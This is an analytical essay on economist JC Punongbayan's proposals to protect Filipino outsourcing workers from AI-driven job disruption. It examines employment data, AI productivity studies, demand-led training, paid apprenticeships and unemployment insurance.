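# JC Punongbayan's proposals for protecting Filipino workers from AI-driven job disruption

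## Punongbayan and the problem his proposals address

JC Punongbayan is a Filipino economist, an assistant professor at the University of the Philippines School of Economics, a visiting fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, and a columnist for the news site Rappler. In a November 2026 commentary for The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, he explains what he thinks AI is doing to Philippine work and what government and employers should do about it. He calls for training that leads to real vacancies and for paid routes into skilled work, basing both proposals on his diagnosis of one industry. He does not mention any earlier columns he wrote on AI or indicate that he has changed his mind.

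### The industry and its weight in the economy

The industry is information technology and business process management (IT-BPM), in which Filipinos provide customer support, back-office work and technical services to mostly foreign clients. Many people still use the older name, business process outsourcing (BPO). Punongbayan takes his totals from the industry's main trade group, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), which counted about 1.9 million workers and US$40 billion in revenue in 2025. Contact centres accounted for 89% of the industry's employment and 83% of its revenue in 2024, according to AMRO, the research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Those shares imply that a worker elsewhere in the industry brought in about two-thirds more revenue than a contact-centre worker.

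The country depends on this income to pay for imports. The economist Cielito Habito pointed out in 2025 that BPO earnings and remittances from Filipinos abroad each came to US$38 billion in 2024, and together make up for weak exports of goods. The industry's spending also supports property, shops, transport and restaurants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, puts BPO revenue at 7.4% of GDP in 2023 and the industry's workers at only about 3% of the workforce. A bad year for the industry would therefore hurt the economy out of proportion to its share of jobs.

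### What growing payrolls can settle

Employment in Philippine contact centres is still growing. Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, reported figures from the industry's own association, which counted 1.62 million full-time workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and projected 1.73 million for 2026. An industry that adds about 60,000 jobs in a year is hardly being "wiped out", as Punongbayan remarks.

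He does not rule out that AI has displaced workers. Firms can close some posts while they open others, and total employment shows only the net change. If a company cuts 500 people who answered routine chats and hires 700 to handle insurance claims, its headcount rises by 200 even though 500 people lost their jobs. Hiring might also have been stronger without automation, which payroll counts cannot show. In June, a column in The Manila Times (2026) had made the related argument that the sector can keep growing while its entry-level work shrinks.

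IBPAP originally aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reported IBPAP's newer outlook of 1.85 million to 2.14 million workers and revenue of US$43.3 billion to US$50.5 billion. Reaching the old target from 1.9 million workers in 2025 required three years of growth at (2.5 ÷ 1.9)^(1/3) − 1, or 9.6% a year, while reaching the top of the new range requires 4.0%. Both results match Punongbayan's. Since reported growth in 2025 was 3.7%, he reads the downgrade as partly a correction of an over-ambitious target and says it does not by itself establish an AI shock.

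That is fair of the upper figure, but he leaves out the lower one, 1.85 million, which would mean employment falling by about 0.9% a year. Even the upper figure would require faster growth than the contact centres expect. Their association projects growth of 2.8% for 2026, so the rest of the industry, some 220,000 people, would have to grow by 12% or more for the industry as a whole to reach 4%.

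The revenue figures help explain the wide range. Revenue per worker was about US$21,000 in 2025. If IBPAP's low revenue figure goes with its low headcount, and its high revenue figure with its high headcount, revenue per worker rises 11 or 12% to roughly US$23,500 in 2028 in both cases. The difference between growth and shrinkage is how much work clients send. Jack Madrid, as IBPAP's president, described the new strategy as a shift "from capacity to capability", and Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reported the same message from him in September, as he was leaving the post.

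### Tasks, jobs and the volume of work

Punongbayan explains the industry's resilience by distinguishing tasks from jobs. An AI system can assist with a customer's conversation without replacing the employee who has to resolve the problem. An agent handling a customer's disputed bill looks up the account, works out what went wrong, calms the customer and decides whether to give a refund. Software may look up the account and draft the messages, while the agent still decides on the refund.

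*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a research brief for the International Labour Organization (ILO) by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), describes jobs as bundles of tasks and cites work in which a job's survival depends on the cost of separating those tasks. Where the tasks depend closely on one another, firms tend to reorganise the job and keep it. A job that consists almost entirely of resetting passwords has less of this protection. The brief also covers a telemarketing experiment in which AI identified likely buyers and people handled the persuasion. Stronger agents did better under this arrangement, but it could leave weaker agents with a larger share of difficult cases. Punongbayan has a similar worry about recruits, who have traditionally learned on simpler tasks.

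His evidence that AI can make a worker more useful comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which is more relevant to the Philippines than he indicates. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents, 89% of whom worked outside the United States and more than half of whom worked in Philippine offices. They answered technical questions by chat from American small-business owners on behalf of a large US software company, which employed some of them directly and others through outsourcing firms. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, though agents could ignore it. Agents got access at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, so the researchers could compare changes in the output of those who had the tool with changes among those who did not yet have it.

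With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool, and that newer workers became less likely to quit. These gains help beginners who already have jobs. The researchers had no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired, and they say firms might respond by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace them. The assistant they studied is also about six years old and far weaker than what a client can buy today.

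Whether such gains eliminate jobs depends on the volume of work. If 100 agents each resolve 15% more issues and the number of issues stays the same, the work needs 100 ÷ 1.15, or about 87 agents (the example is an illustration, not Punongbayan's). Keeping all 100 busy would require 15% more issues. If the agents were novices with a 30% gain, the same work would need about 77 of them.

When each agent resolves 15% more issues, the labour cost per issue falls by 13%. If the firm passes the full saving on to clients, they can buy 15% more service for the same total. So the jobs survive only if clients spend at least as much on this labour as before. Punongbayan thinks that cheaper service could bring Philippine firms new clients and larger contracts, and he sees an opportunity in specialised work such as healthcare administration. He acknowledges that demand might rise only slightly, in which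 case fewer workers could handle it.

### The evidence from abroad

Punongbayan cites two reviews, which he dates to June 2026. In one, he reports, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. Figures from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, are consistent with this. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of US workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. These rates exclude graduates who have never had a job, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last occupation.

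The other review is from the ILO and is almost certainly the brief by Merola and colleagues, dated May. They reviewed experiments, company data, studies of online freelancing and surveys of workers and firms, and concluded that large-scale displacement remains limited. Danish administrative records showed essentially no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours through 2024. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years, though on average they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

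These findings count against sweeping claims of mass unemployment, and Punongbayan uses them only for that purpose. They are much weaker evidence about Manila. The surveys in the brief come from Australia, Denmark, Germany, South Korea, Kuwait, the United Kingdom and the United States, and several of these countries buy outsourced services on a large scale. An American company that automates half of its support line can let a Philippine contract lapse without laying off anyone at home, so US employment data would not show the loss.

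Punongbayan wants to watch hiring closely because of another American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline result is that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

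The shortfall came mainly from weaker hiring, with little sign of extra departures. That would be easy to overlook in a contact centre, because industry estimates put turnover at around 60% of agents a year, and a firm can cut its intake of beginners without announcing layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mostly to complement their own work.

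Punongbayan passes on the researchers' well-founded warning that these are early, descriptive indicators and not causal estimates. Critics of an earlier version of the study, cited in the ILO brief, objected that the decline began before ChatGPT and coincided with rising interest rates. The August 2026 revision partly answers them, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and remains when the researchers control for exposure to higher rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Richardson's later update in *Canaries Dashboard* shows the slow drift continuing, with July employment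 up 0.1% on the year in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed.

### How exposed Philippine jobs are

Cucio and Hennig describe how AI could affect different parts of the Philippine workforce, which these studies do not, but Punongbayan's commentary does not use their work. They used the government's October 2022 Labor Force Survey, which covers about 80,000 employed people, and gave each occupation two scores. Exposure measures the overlap between what AI can do and what the occupation requires. Complementarity measures how much the skill level and social setting of the work protect the worker from replacement. The median score divides high from low on each scale, so a "highly exposed" job is highly exposed only relative to other jobs.

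About a third of workers were classified as highly exposed to AI. Of these, 61% were in jobs with high complementarity, where AI is more likely to help workers than replace them. The rest, 14% of the whole workforce, were in jobs at risk of displacement, and BPO had the highest proportion of such jobs of any sector. The most exposed workers tended to be young, female, urban, college-educated and well paid.

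This supports Punongbayan in looking first at call centres and young entrants, but it is in tension with his main reason for calm. The IMF paper classes BPO workers as unlikely to be complemented by AI, yet in the customer-support study AI did complement such workers, many of them in the Philippines. The two findings can be reconciled, because the IMF scores are forecasts based on what an occupation involves and do not record job losses. They also rely on survey data collected a month before ChatGPT appeared. The experiment recorded what happened when one company chose a tool that left the agent in charge. Other companies could choose differently, and neither source can be used to predict how many will.

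### US proposals against offshoring

Philippine hiring could also slow for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Punongbayan points to the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which has bipartisan support, and to proposals by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, to bring call-centre work back to the US. In June, The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) described a Philippine outsourcing executive who was already worried about difficult times ahead.

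The rules could do damage even if they never take effect, because clients who expect restrictions may postpone a Philippine expansion now. Punongbayan wants researchers to study this chilling effect separately from automation. That will be difficult, because both would first reduce openings for new agents, and a client who postpones an expansion may be both waiting on Congress and testing a chatbot.

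## Job training tied to employer demand, and paid routes for new workers

Philippine officials and executives often tell workers to "upskill" without saying what job the training will lead to. In The Straits Times, Punongbayan wants them to answer "upskill into what?" first. He asks government agencies and IBPAP to find out which tasks employers need done, which skills workers lack and which jobs a trainee could realistically enter. He says publicly supported training should then follow that demand.

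A training plan can easily fail to check whether trainees could realistically get the jobs. For example, a hypothetical outsourcing firm that contests rejected insurance claims for American hospitals needs people who can read a claim, work out why the insurer refused it and write an appeal. Applicants may have good English but no knowledge of US insurance rules, which a course can teach. But if every vacancy requires two years' experience with claims, even a well-taught course won't get them hired.

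Punongbayan accepts that nobody can map every future job while AI is developing so fast. He therefore asks for training based on demand that employers have already shown, with courses that change as the work changes. He would judge the training by how many trainees get jobs, how many keep them and what they earn. Otherwise, he writes, upskilling risks becoming "a promise of employability without a credible route to employment". He does not name the responsible agencies, though the Technical Education and Skills Development Authority (TESDA), which runs vocational training, is an obvious candidate. He also does not say how soon after a course the results should be measured.

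### Judging a course by its results

Enrolment figures can make a weak programme look like a success. In an invented example, 2,000 people apply for a course with 1,000 places, and the organisers choose by lottery, so the applicants who get places and those who don't are alike at the start.

| Outcome | 1,000 people offered a place | 1,000 people not offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the course | 900 | – |
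| Found a job in the field within six months | 300 | 280 |
| Still worked in the field after a year | 150 | 140 |
| Average monthly earnings after a year, including people without work | 11,000 pesos | 11,000 pesos |

The organisers could truthfully report that they had filled every place and that 90% of trainees had finished. But only 30% of trainees, or 300 people, found jobs in the field, and half of them left it within a year. In the comparison group, 280 people found such jobs without the course, so it added only about 20 placements and 10 lasting jobs. Average earnings did not rise, because the few extra people in the field would have earned about as much elsewhere.

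Punongbayan's measures would show the low placement rate, but he does not ask for a comparison group. Without one, an agency would credit the course with all 300 jobs. This matters more if the agency pays training providers by results, because providers can then raise their placement rate by picking applicants whom employers would have hired anyway. Punongbayan knows why a comparison group is needed, since the UP School of Economics lists causal inference among the courses he teaches.

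A public programme also needs to define retention, probably as staying in work at similar or better pay with any employer. Around 60% of agents in the industry leave their employer each year, and a trainee who moves to a rival for higher pay has benefited even though the first firm has lost a worker.

The date on which a programme counts its placements can also distort its results. FINEX's *Why many college graduates are unemployed* (2025), from the country's association of financial executives, cites official data showing that unemployment among college graduates rose by 3.6 percentage points between December 2024 and June 2025, a rise that coincided with graduation season. A programme that counted its placements in June could look worse than an identical one that counted them in December.

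Punongbayan's claim that courses linked to vacancies would do better is plausible, but he cites no evaluation of a Philippine training scheme and no evidence on how many more people such courses would help find jobs.

### The government's programmes

The most concrete public commitment came in 2025. People Matters' *Philippines pours 740 million pesos into IT and BPO upskilling* reported that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had approved a 740 million peso training programme for outsourcing workers, college students and "near-hires", people who narrowly miss the standard for a job. Training was to begin in the second half of the year.

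The article gives the number of trainees inconsistently, as up to 340,000 a year and as 340,000 over three years. If the 740 million pesos covers 340,000 people in total, that is about 2,180 pesos each, a little under US$40. If it covers 340,000 people in each of three years, that is about 725 pesos each. The most generous reading is that it pays for only the first year of a three-year programme for 340,000 people, which gives about 6,500 pesos each. IBPAP described the money as contributing to the three-year goal, so there may be other funding.

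On any of these readings, the public money could pay for a short course, perhaps online, but hardly for months of supervised practice. A low cost per trainee also does not guarantee good value. At 2,180 pesos each, training the hypothetical cohort of 1,000 would cost about 2.2 million pesos, or about 218,000 pesos for each of the 10 additional lasting jobs.

Private training for specialised work costs far more. *Amid AI job losses threat* (Ayeng, 2026) linked to reports that Amihan Global Strategies, a Philippine technology company, is investing US$1 million to train 1,000 to 2,000 engineers who would install AI systems in clients' businesses. That is US$500 to US$1,000 per engineer, at least 13 times the roughly US$40 in the public scheme. The comparison is loose because the two programmes train people for different work, but the public budget was evidently not designed to retrain call-centre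 agents as engineers.

It is also unclear how many new jobs the trainees could enter. There would be 340,000 trainees, but even the top of IBPAP's range for 2028 would mean only 250,000 more jobs than in 2025, Newsbytes.PH reported. The training can still help, because staff turnover creates vacancies and many trainees already work in the industry. For those workers, success may mean keeping their jobs as the work changes.

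IBPAP's own survey suggests that retraining current employees is the larger task. FinancialAdviser.ph reported that 8% of firms had cut staff because of AI and 13% had added staff, while nearly half of member companies said roles were shifting and upskilling was essential. Employers have good reason to pay for much of this retraining, since they already employ the workers and know what the new work involves. Public money would probably add more if it went to applicants no firm has hired yet.

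The government has continued to expand its programmes. Geducos (2026), in *PBBM pushes AI, digital upskilling for ‘jobs of the future’*, reported that Marcos met private-sector advisers on 5 August to discuss more AI and digital training and working more closely with companies and universities on the mismatch between skills and jobs. Ayeng reported that on 6 November, four days before Punongbayan's commentary appeared, the presidential press officer Claire Castro responded to new figures showing 2.86 million Filipinos out of work by emphasising reskilling and the matching of skills to jobs. Castro said that high-tech jobs "may open" in the future, whereas Punongbayan wants evidence of the openings first. In the same article, the consultant Rey Lugtu made a different complaint, that the government's AI training needs to go beyond seminars to hands-on use.

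Officials were more relaxed about AI in 2024. Arsenio Balisacan, then the planning secretary, told reporters he was "not so worried" about it and compared it to the arrival of computers and the internet. In BusinessMirror, he called for an "agile, flexible" labour force that would treat AI as a tool, and gave the example of people using ChatGPT and Grammarly to write better letters and research. This was sensible advice for people who had secure jobs and access to a chatbot, but it did not tell school-leavers what to study.

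### Forecasting demand

In *Will AI kill our BPOs?*, published in July 2025, Cielito Habito urged government and business to train people in data analytics, cybersecurity, business intelligence and the management of AI models. He also wanted education to prepare them for services that are harder to automate, such as health information management, complex financial analysis and legal support. More than a year later, Punongbayan listed similar work as promising: complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated processes.

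Some of Habito's examples quickly became outdated. He listed medical transcription and document review as work that requires human judgement, but software can now do much of the transcription and a first reading of the documents. People still have to check the results and handle unusual cases, but this may require fewer, more experienced workers. A student who started a two-year medical transcription course when his column appeared would still have more than six months left.

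"Demonstrated demand", Punongbayan's safeguard against guesswork, has a related weakness, which is that it reflects the recent past. Call centres had strong demand for clerical and customer-service skills for many years. Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026) reports remarks that Elizabeth King of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made to a Philippine policy conference in September. She said the jobs most vulnerable to AI, meaning clerical support, are "exactly the jobs we have been investing in". An agency that had followed employers' demand could have made the same investment.

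The delay between survey and graduation makes this worse. If an agency takes six months to survey employers, another six to approve a course and a year to teach it, the first graduates arrive two years after employers described their needs. Shorter courses would help, as would asking firms to commit to a number of interviews or jobs before a course begins, since a firm can report a skills shortage without promising to hire anyone. IBPAP has useful knowledge of what clients want, but its members benefit from a large supply of workers trained at public expense, so an agency should check its estimates against actual hiring.

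Job advertisements are another source of information about employer demand. In April 2026, the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), the government's economic policy research institute, held a webinar on the subject. Alexis Antoniades, of Georgetown University in Qatar, described an analysis of more than 1.5 billion vacancies in the United States and China. According to PIDS, he found that employers increasingly ask for the same digital skills across different occupations, such as programming, data analysis and data visualisation. He also said that communication and critical thinking were becoming more important and that companies were moving from hiring by degree to hiring by skill.

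His findings support broader training than Punongbayan's question seems to suggest. If one kind of job disappears, someone who has learned to analyse data has more alternatives than someone who has learned a single client's billing system. But "data analysis" is so broad that a course in it may not qualify anyone for a particular vacancy. A reasonable compromise is to teach general skills through actual job tasks, such as analysing rejected insurance claims. The advertisements also come from two very large economies that differ from the Philippines, so a local count of vacancies would be a better guide to what Philippine employers want.

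The research group IBON, a longstanding critic of the country's reliance on foreign investment, does not accept employers' demand as the starting point. It argues in *Philippine economy* (2026) that the government has depended too much on that investment and on "market-driven upskilling", and that the approach has failed. Punongbayan insists on realistic openings partly because training cannot create vacancies. But when vacancies are scarce, an agency following his procedure would train fewer people, and the procedure would not provide work for the rest.

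### Keeping a way in for beginners

Punongbayan's second proposal is that employers offer paid apprenticeships and supervised progression into more demanding roles. Recruits have traditionally learned by doing simple work. A new agent, for example, resets passwords and answers routine questions before taking on a disputed bill. If software does the routine work, firms will still need people who can handle disputes, but recruits will no longer be able to learn this way. Without paid training routes, he warns, the industry will demand experienced workers while weakening its ability to train them.

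He does not describe what such an apprenticeship would involve. In the invented claims firm, a recruit might begin with old cases, writing an appeal and comparing it with the one that succeeded. The recruit could then check appeals drafted by AI, with an experienced colleague reviewing the corrections. After that the recruit would take small live claims and finally a full caseload, with a pay rise at each stage.

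At the same webinar, Chelsea Nicole Pineda presented a study by the labour department's research institute in which only 6% of surveyed firms reported cutting staff because of AI. Workers nonetheless said that their workload had increased, and some now spend extra time checking AI output for errors, PIDS reported. Beginners who don't know what a correct answer looks like will find this checking difficult, which is a good argument for supervising them.

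Antoniades sees the same danger in other professions. He asked how countries will get senior lawyers or experienced finance professionals if firms stop hiring at entry level. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did in his time (*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). He would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working towards them. This is a thought experiment about an unusual office, but it shows how a manager can value training young economists and still not hire them.

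However, the faster learning in the customer-support study suggests that an AI assistant could make apprenticeships cheaper, because firms would have to support each recruit for less time before the work paid for itself.

### Who pays when a trained worker can leave

An employer that trains people well may lose them to competitors before it recovers the cost. Suppose that a six-month apprenticeship costs a firm 90,000 pesos, after allowing for the work the apprentice does, and that the trained worker then brings in 4,000 pesos a month more than the firm pays in wages and other costs. The firm needs 22.5 months after the training to recover its money. But if 60% of workers leave each year, the average stay is about 20 months (1 ÷ 0.6 years), which leaves only 14 months after the apprenticeship. On these invented figures, the firm makes a loss. A rival that trained nobody can offer the worker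 an extra 2,000 pesos a month and still make a profit.

The more useful a skill is to other employers, the more reluctant a firm is to pay for training in it. This is a problem for Punongbayan's proposal because he wants trainees to have good prospects in the wider labour market. He says that firms need apprenticeships but does not say who should pay for them.

Apprentices could pay part of the cost of training by accepting lower wages while they learn, though few young Filipinos from poor families could afford that for long. A firm could require workers to repay the cost if they leave early, which protects its investment but can trap people in bad jobs and puts the risk on those least able to bear it. Higher pay after training would encourage workers to stay but would reduce the firm's monthly gain.

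A shared fund looks more promising. All outsourcing firms would contribute in proportion to their payrolls, and those that took apprentices would draw money out, so a company that hired trained workers from its rivals would at least have helped pay for their training. Public money could cover part of the supervisors' time, on condition that apprentices moved into regular jobs. Otherwise, firms might use apprentices as cheap temporary labour and replace them every six months. In the example above, the expected shortfall is at least 10,000 pesos per apprentice (90,000 minus 20 × 4,000), and more once the training months are subtracted. Even 10,000 pesos is well above the 2,180 pesos per head in the government's upskilling programme.

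The Enterprise-Based Education and Training Framework Act, passed in 2024, already provides a legal basis for workplace training. It puts apprenticeships and other company training under a common framework led by TESDA. Punongbayan does not mention the Act, but his second proposal could use it without waiting for a new law. The Makati Business Club, an association of business executives, welcomed the Act as a way to reskill and upskill thousands of workers, and cited a 2024 PIDS study in which 29% of Filipino workers lacked the skills for in-demand jobs. The club also wants Congress to pass a Lifelong Learning Development Framework Act. How many apprenticeships the existing law produces in outsourcing will depend on whether its support covers losses like the one in the example.

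### Schools before training

Applicants for training in specialised work need to read well, reason about numbers and express themselves clearly. Punongbayan has written about Philippine schools for years. In *Dismal PISA rankings*, a Rappler column, he treated the country's results in the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, as a wake-up call. In a later column he called the learning crisis "nothing short of a national emergency", but welcomed education officials' becoming less defensive about it. He also wrote *Addressing the Philippines’ Education Crisis*, a commentary for ISEAS, in December 2024.

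Punongbayan's academic work also deals with education and training. In his CV, Punongbayan (2025) lists a 2016 policy note on making senior high school work and a consultancy on vocational training in Laos for the Asian Development Bank. Going by their titles, his papers include one with two co-authors on declining returns to education in the Philippines between 2005 and 2022, and another on whether university students get lower grades when their degree does not match their high-school track. He does not use this work in his commentary on AI, where he makes no proposals for schools.

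Others do connect the two. Habito finds it "hard to be optimistic" about outsourcing when Filipino students do so badly in international tests and the mismatch between graduates' skills and available jobs seems to be growing. PIDS's *Soft skills in an AI future* describes a study by Allan Bernardo, Jose Ramon Albert and colleagues, who warn that weak soft skills leave young Filipinos ill-prepared for AI. According to FINEX, college graduates had replaced high-school graduates as the largest educational group among the unemployed.

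There is less agreement about how closely schools should follow employers. A retired University of the Philippines professor, writing for the Management Association of the Philippines, suggests that academic programmes should develop critical thinking and leave vocational skills to TESDA and other technical schools. IBON's *Reframed curriculum* (2026) objects more strongly, comparing classrooms to production lines that turn out workers for global supply chains. Punongbayan's proposals are compatible with the professor's division, since they would tie only publicly supported job training to vacancies. A short course can teach an adult the rules of American health insurance, but it leaves little time to teach the reading skills needed for a complicated claim if the adult did not learn them in ten years of school.

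## Income support for displaced workers and growth beyond call centres

Some displaced agents will take a well-designed course and still not find a job that pays as much as their old one. They will need money while they look, and employers outside the call centres will have to hire them. Punongbayan proposes no income support in The Straits Times. He has argued for it at length in columns about the pandemic, but he wrote those before ChatGPT existed and did not connect income support with AI.

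### Punongbayan's case for a safety net

In late March 2020, as the country locked down, Punongbayan proposed unemployment insurance that would replace workers' full salaries for several months (*‘Freezing’ the PH economy*). He said this could not help vendors, street sweepers and tricycle drivers, who have no employer to insure them. For them he suggested cash, either through 4Ps, the existing programme for poor families, or as a temporary universal basic income, a fixed sum for every Filipino or household.

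By mid-April he had evidence that such payments are hard to set up during a crisis. The welfare department had paid 3.7 million of the 4.4 million 4Ps households, which already had cash cards, but only 170,989 of about 14 million other eligible households. Writing in Rappler, he called the country's social protection "fragmented and puny", at about 1% of national income, and asked for permanent safety nets that would cover more people. He estimated that paying 1,000 pesos once to everyone aged 10 or over would cost 87.2 billion pesos. Twelve such payments would cost about 1.05 trillion pesos, nearly a quarter of the government's 2021 budget.

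A year later, in Rappler's *Why Congress needs to pass Bayanihan 3 now* (2021), he backed a 420 billion peso relief bill that included 82 billion for wage subsidies and unemployment assistance. The government's economic managers had rejected an earlier, larger package as "not fundable". He replied that the government could borrow, and asked why it was pushing a corporate tax cut if it had so little money. Borrowing is a reasonable way to pay for one terrible year, but it is less suited to AI, which could displace workers year after year, because a permanent benefit needs a permanent source of income.

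His point about delivery applies more directly to AI. If officials start listing eligible people only after the jobs have gone, the money arrives late.

### What a laid-off agent can claim now

The Social Security Act of 2018 (Republic Act 11199) created an involuntary separation benefit. In a Philippine Senate statement, Senator Richard Gordon, the law's author, called it the country's first unemployment insurance. Section 14-B, as quoted by Alburo Alburo and Associates Law Offices, sets the benefit at 50% of the worker's average monthly salary credit for up to two months. The salary credit is the amount of pay, up to a ceiling, used to calculate a worker's contributions. The Social Security System (SSS) pays both months in one sum.

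Under the SSS rules, a claimant must be no older than 60 (50 for mineworkers, 55 for jockeys) and must have paid at least 36 monthly contributions, 12 of them in the 18 months before the job ended. Workers can claim once every three years and must file within a year, and the labour department must certify that they lost the job involuntarily. Workers dismissed for misconduct get nothing, and those who resign qualify only for reasons such as abuse by the employer.

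An agent might earn 30,000 pesos a month, the middle of the range that Donald Lim, a business executive, gives for outsourcing workers in BusinessWorld. Gordon spoke in 2019 of 10,000 pesos a month for someone contributing at the maximum, which implies that the 50% rate applies to no more than 20,000 pesos of monthly pay. With that ceiling, the agent would receive 10,000 pesos a month for two months, a total of about 20 days' pay. If the agent needs six months to find another job, the benefit would replace 11% of the 180,000 pesos in lost wages.

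Separation pay from the employer can be worth much more. The Labor Code requires at least a month's pay for each year of service when a firm replaces workers with labour-saving devices or makes them redundant, so a worker with four years' service would receive at least 120,000 pesos. If the firm retrenches to prevent losses, the rate is half that.

A laid-off recruit with two years of contributions gets nothing from the SSS and little from the employer. Punongbayan worries most about beginners, and a graduate who can't find a first job has no claim at all. Agents on "floating status", whose employer has no work for them but has not dismissed them, also cannot claim, because the SSS does not count them as separated while they wait to be recalled. If a claimant finds work within two months, the SSS can deduct some or all of the payment from later benefits.

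### Proposals to do more, and the objections

Labor Secretary Bienvenido Laguesma has said that "protection does not mean retention". According to People Matters' *World Bank flags AI threat to Philippine jobs*, he meant that protecting workers could involve upgrading their skills, helping them find other jobs and providing social safety nets. This is sensible, since a law that barred firms from cutting jobs would also discourage them from creating new ones. But it relies on a safety net that currently amounts to 20 days' pay for the agent in the example. Laguesma also said that AI "cannot replace" workers, which is hard to reconcile with planning help for those it does replace.

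Lim wants emergency unemployment insurance, along with subsidised healthcare and mental health support. He cites a Bloomberg report of an outsourcing company that closed a business line and laid off more than 2,000 people after an AI system took over a major account. He does not say how much the insurance should pay or for how long. The experience of April 2020 is a good reason to have the insurance in place before an emergency.

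Older proposals were more detailed. Medenilla (2018) reported on a study by Benjamin Dalumpines of the labour department's research institute that compared schemes in China, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Dalumpines proposed universal coverage through a fund run by the SSS, with contributions from employers, workers and the government. In August 2020 the planning agency, NEDA, supported a House bill by Stella Quimbo for a national unemployment insurance programme. Manila Bulletin's *NEDA supports House unemployment insurance bill* (2020) reports that an official told the committee that Philippine benefits were low compared with other countries' and that the system could cover more people, pay more and last longer. Quimbo was promoting the idea again two years later as House Bill 490, the "PhiJobs Act", according to Inquirer's *Lawmaker pushes for unemployment insurance* (2022).

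Cost is the usual objection, and Dalumpines himself said a scheme would first need an actuarial valuation. As a rough estimate, suppose 100,000 of the outsourcing industry's 1.9 million workers lost their jobs in one year, everyone in the industry earned 30,000 pesos a month, and each displaced worker received half pay for six months with no ceiling. The total would be 9 billion pesos, or 1.3% of the industry's annual payroll. Contributions could cover that if the fund had already built up reserves, since claims rise as contributions fall. Full pay, which Punongbayan wanted in 2020, would double the cost. It made sense in a lockdown, when the government did not want people out looking for work, but it is harder to defend when the aim is to help people find new jobs.

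Workers would also have trouble proving that they qualify for a benefit reserved for people displaced by AI. When a foreign client lets a contract lapse, the agents may never learn whether a chatbot took over their calls. The existing SSS benefit covers redundancy, retrenchment and closure as well as labour-saving devices, so workers do not have to show that software was responsible.

The protections in Senator Erwin Tulfo's Senate Bill 2563 do depend on why a worker is laid off. Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026) reported the bill the day before Punongbayan's commentary appeared. Employers would have to show that they were adopting AI in good faith and for valid economic reasons, such as saving money, and that they had no option but to adopt it and dismiss the affected workers. They would also have to give six months' notice, try reskilling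 first and provide higher separation pay. For the agent in the example, the notice period would be worth 180,000 pesos in wages, nine times the SSS payment, and would leave time for a proper course. But the more an AI layoff costs, the more reason a firm has to call it something else, such as retrenchment after losing a client. The firm could also hire fewer people, which requires no notice. Requiring longer notice for every redundancy would be harder to evade, but more expensive for firms in real financial trouble.

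Informal workers are the most difficult case. Many Filipinos work online as freelance assistants for foreign clients, and a client who switches to AI simply stops sending work. In PIDS's *Ms. Oren's interview with GovMedia*, PIDS researcher Queen Cel Oren calls for insurance and upskilling for gig workers. Insurance for them would need a test of lost work other than a dismissal letter, perhaps a sharp fall in declared income, which is easy to fake. In 2020 Punongbayan proposed cash payments regardless of employment, and this still looks like the most workable answer, at the price already given. The government has meanwhile approved a roadmap meant to strengthen social protection as technology changes, but Human Resources Online's *Philippines approves roadmap to equip workers for digital and green economy shifts* (2026) describes a focus on construction and transport rather than the office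 jobs most exposed to AI.

### Harder work for the same clients

Punongbayan proposes seeking growth in more specialised outsourcing, such as financial analysis and healthcare administration. He says this work requires knowledge of the client's field, sound judgement and safeguards for confidential information, and that chatbots would struggle to replace skilful, trustworthy service from a person. Lim has a similar plan for "knowledge process outsourcing". He proposes five years of training, support for start-ups and incentives for firms that hire retrained workers or combine agents with AI. Lim reports that the healthcare outsourcing association already trains people in medical coding, telehealth support and health analytics.

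The strategy has the advantage of starting with the country's existing clients and firms, but its weakness is scale. If contact centres shed a tenth of their workers, the rest of the industry would have to grow by about three-quarters to employ them all. Contact-centre firms can help by moving into complex support themselves, but a client needs fewer agents to handle disputed bills than it once needed to handle all its calls.

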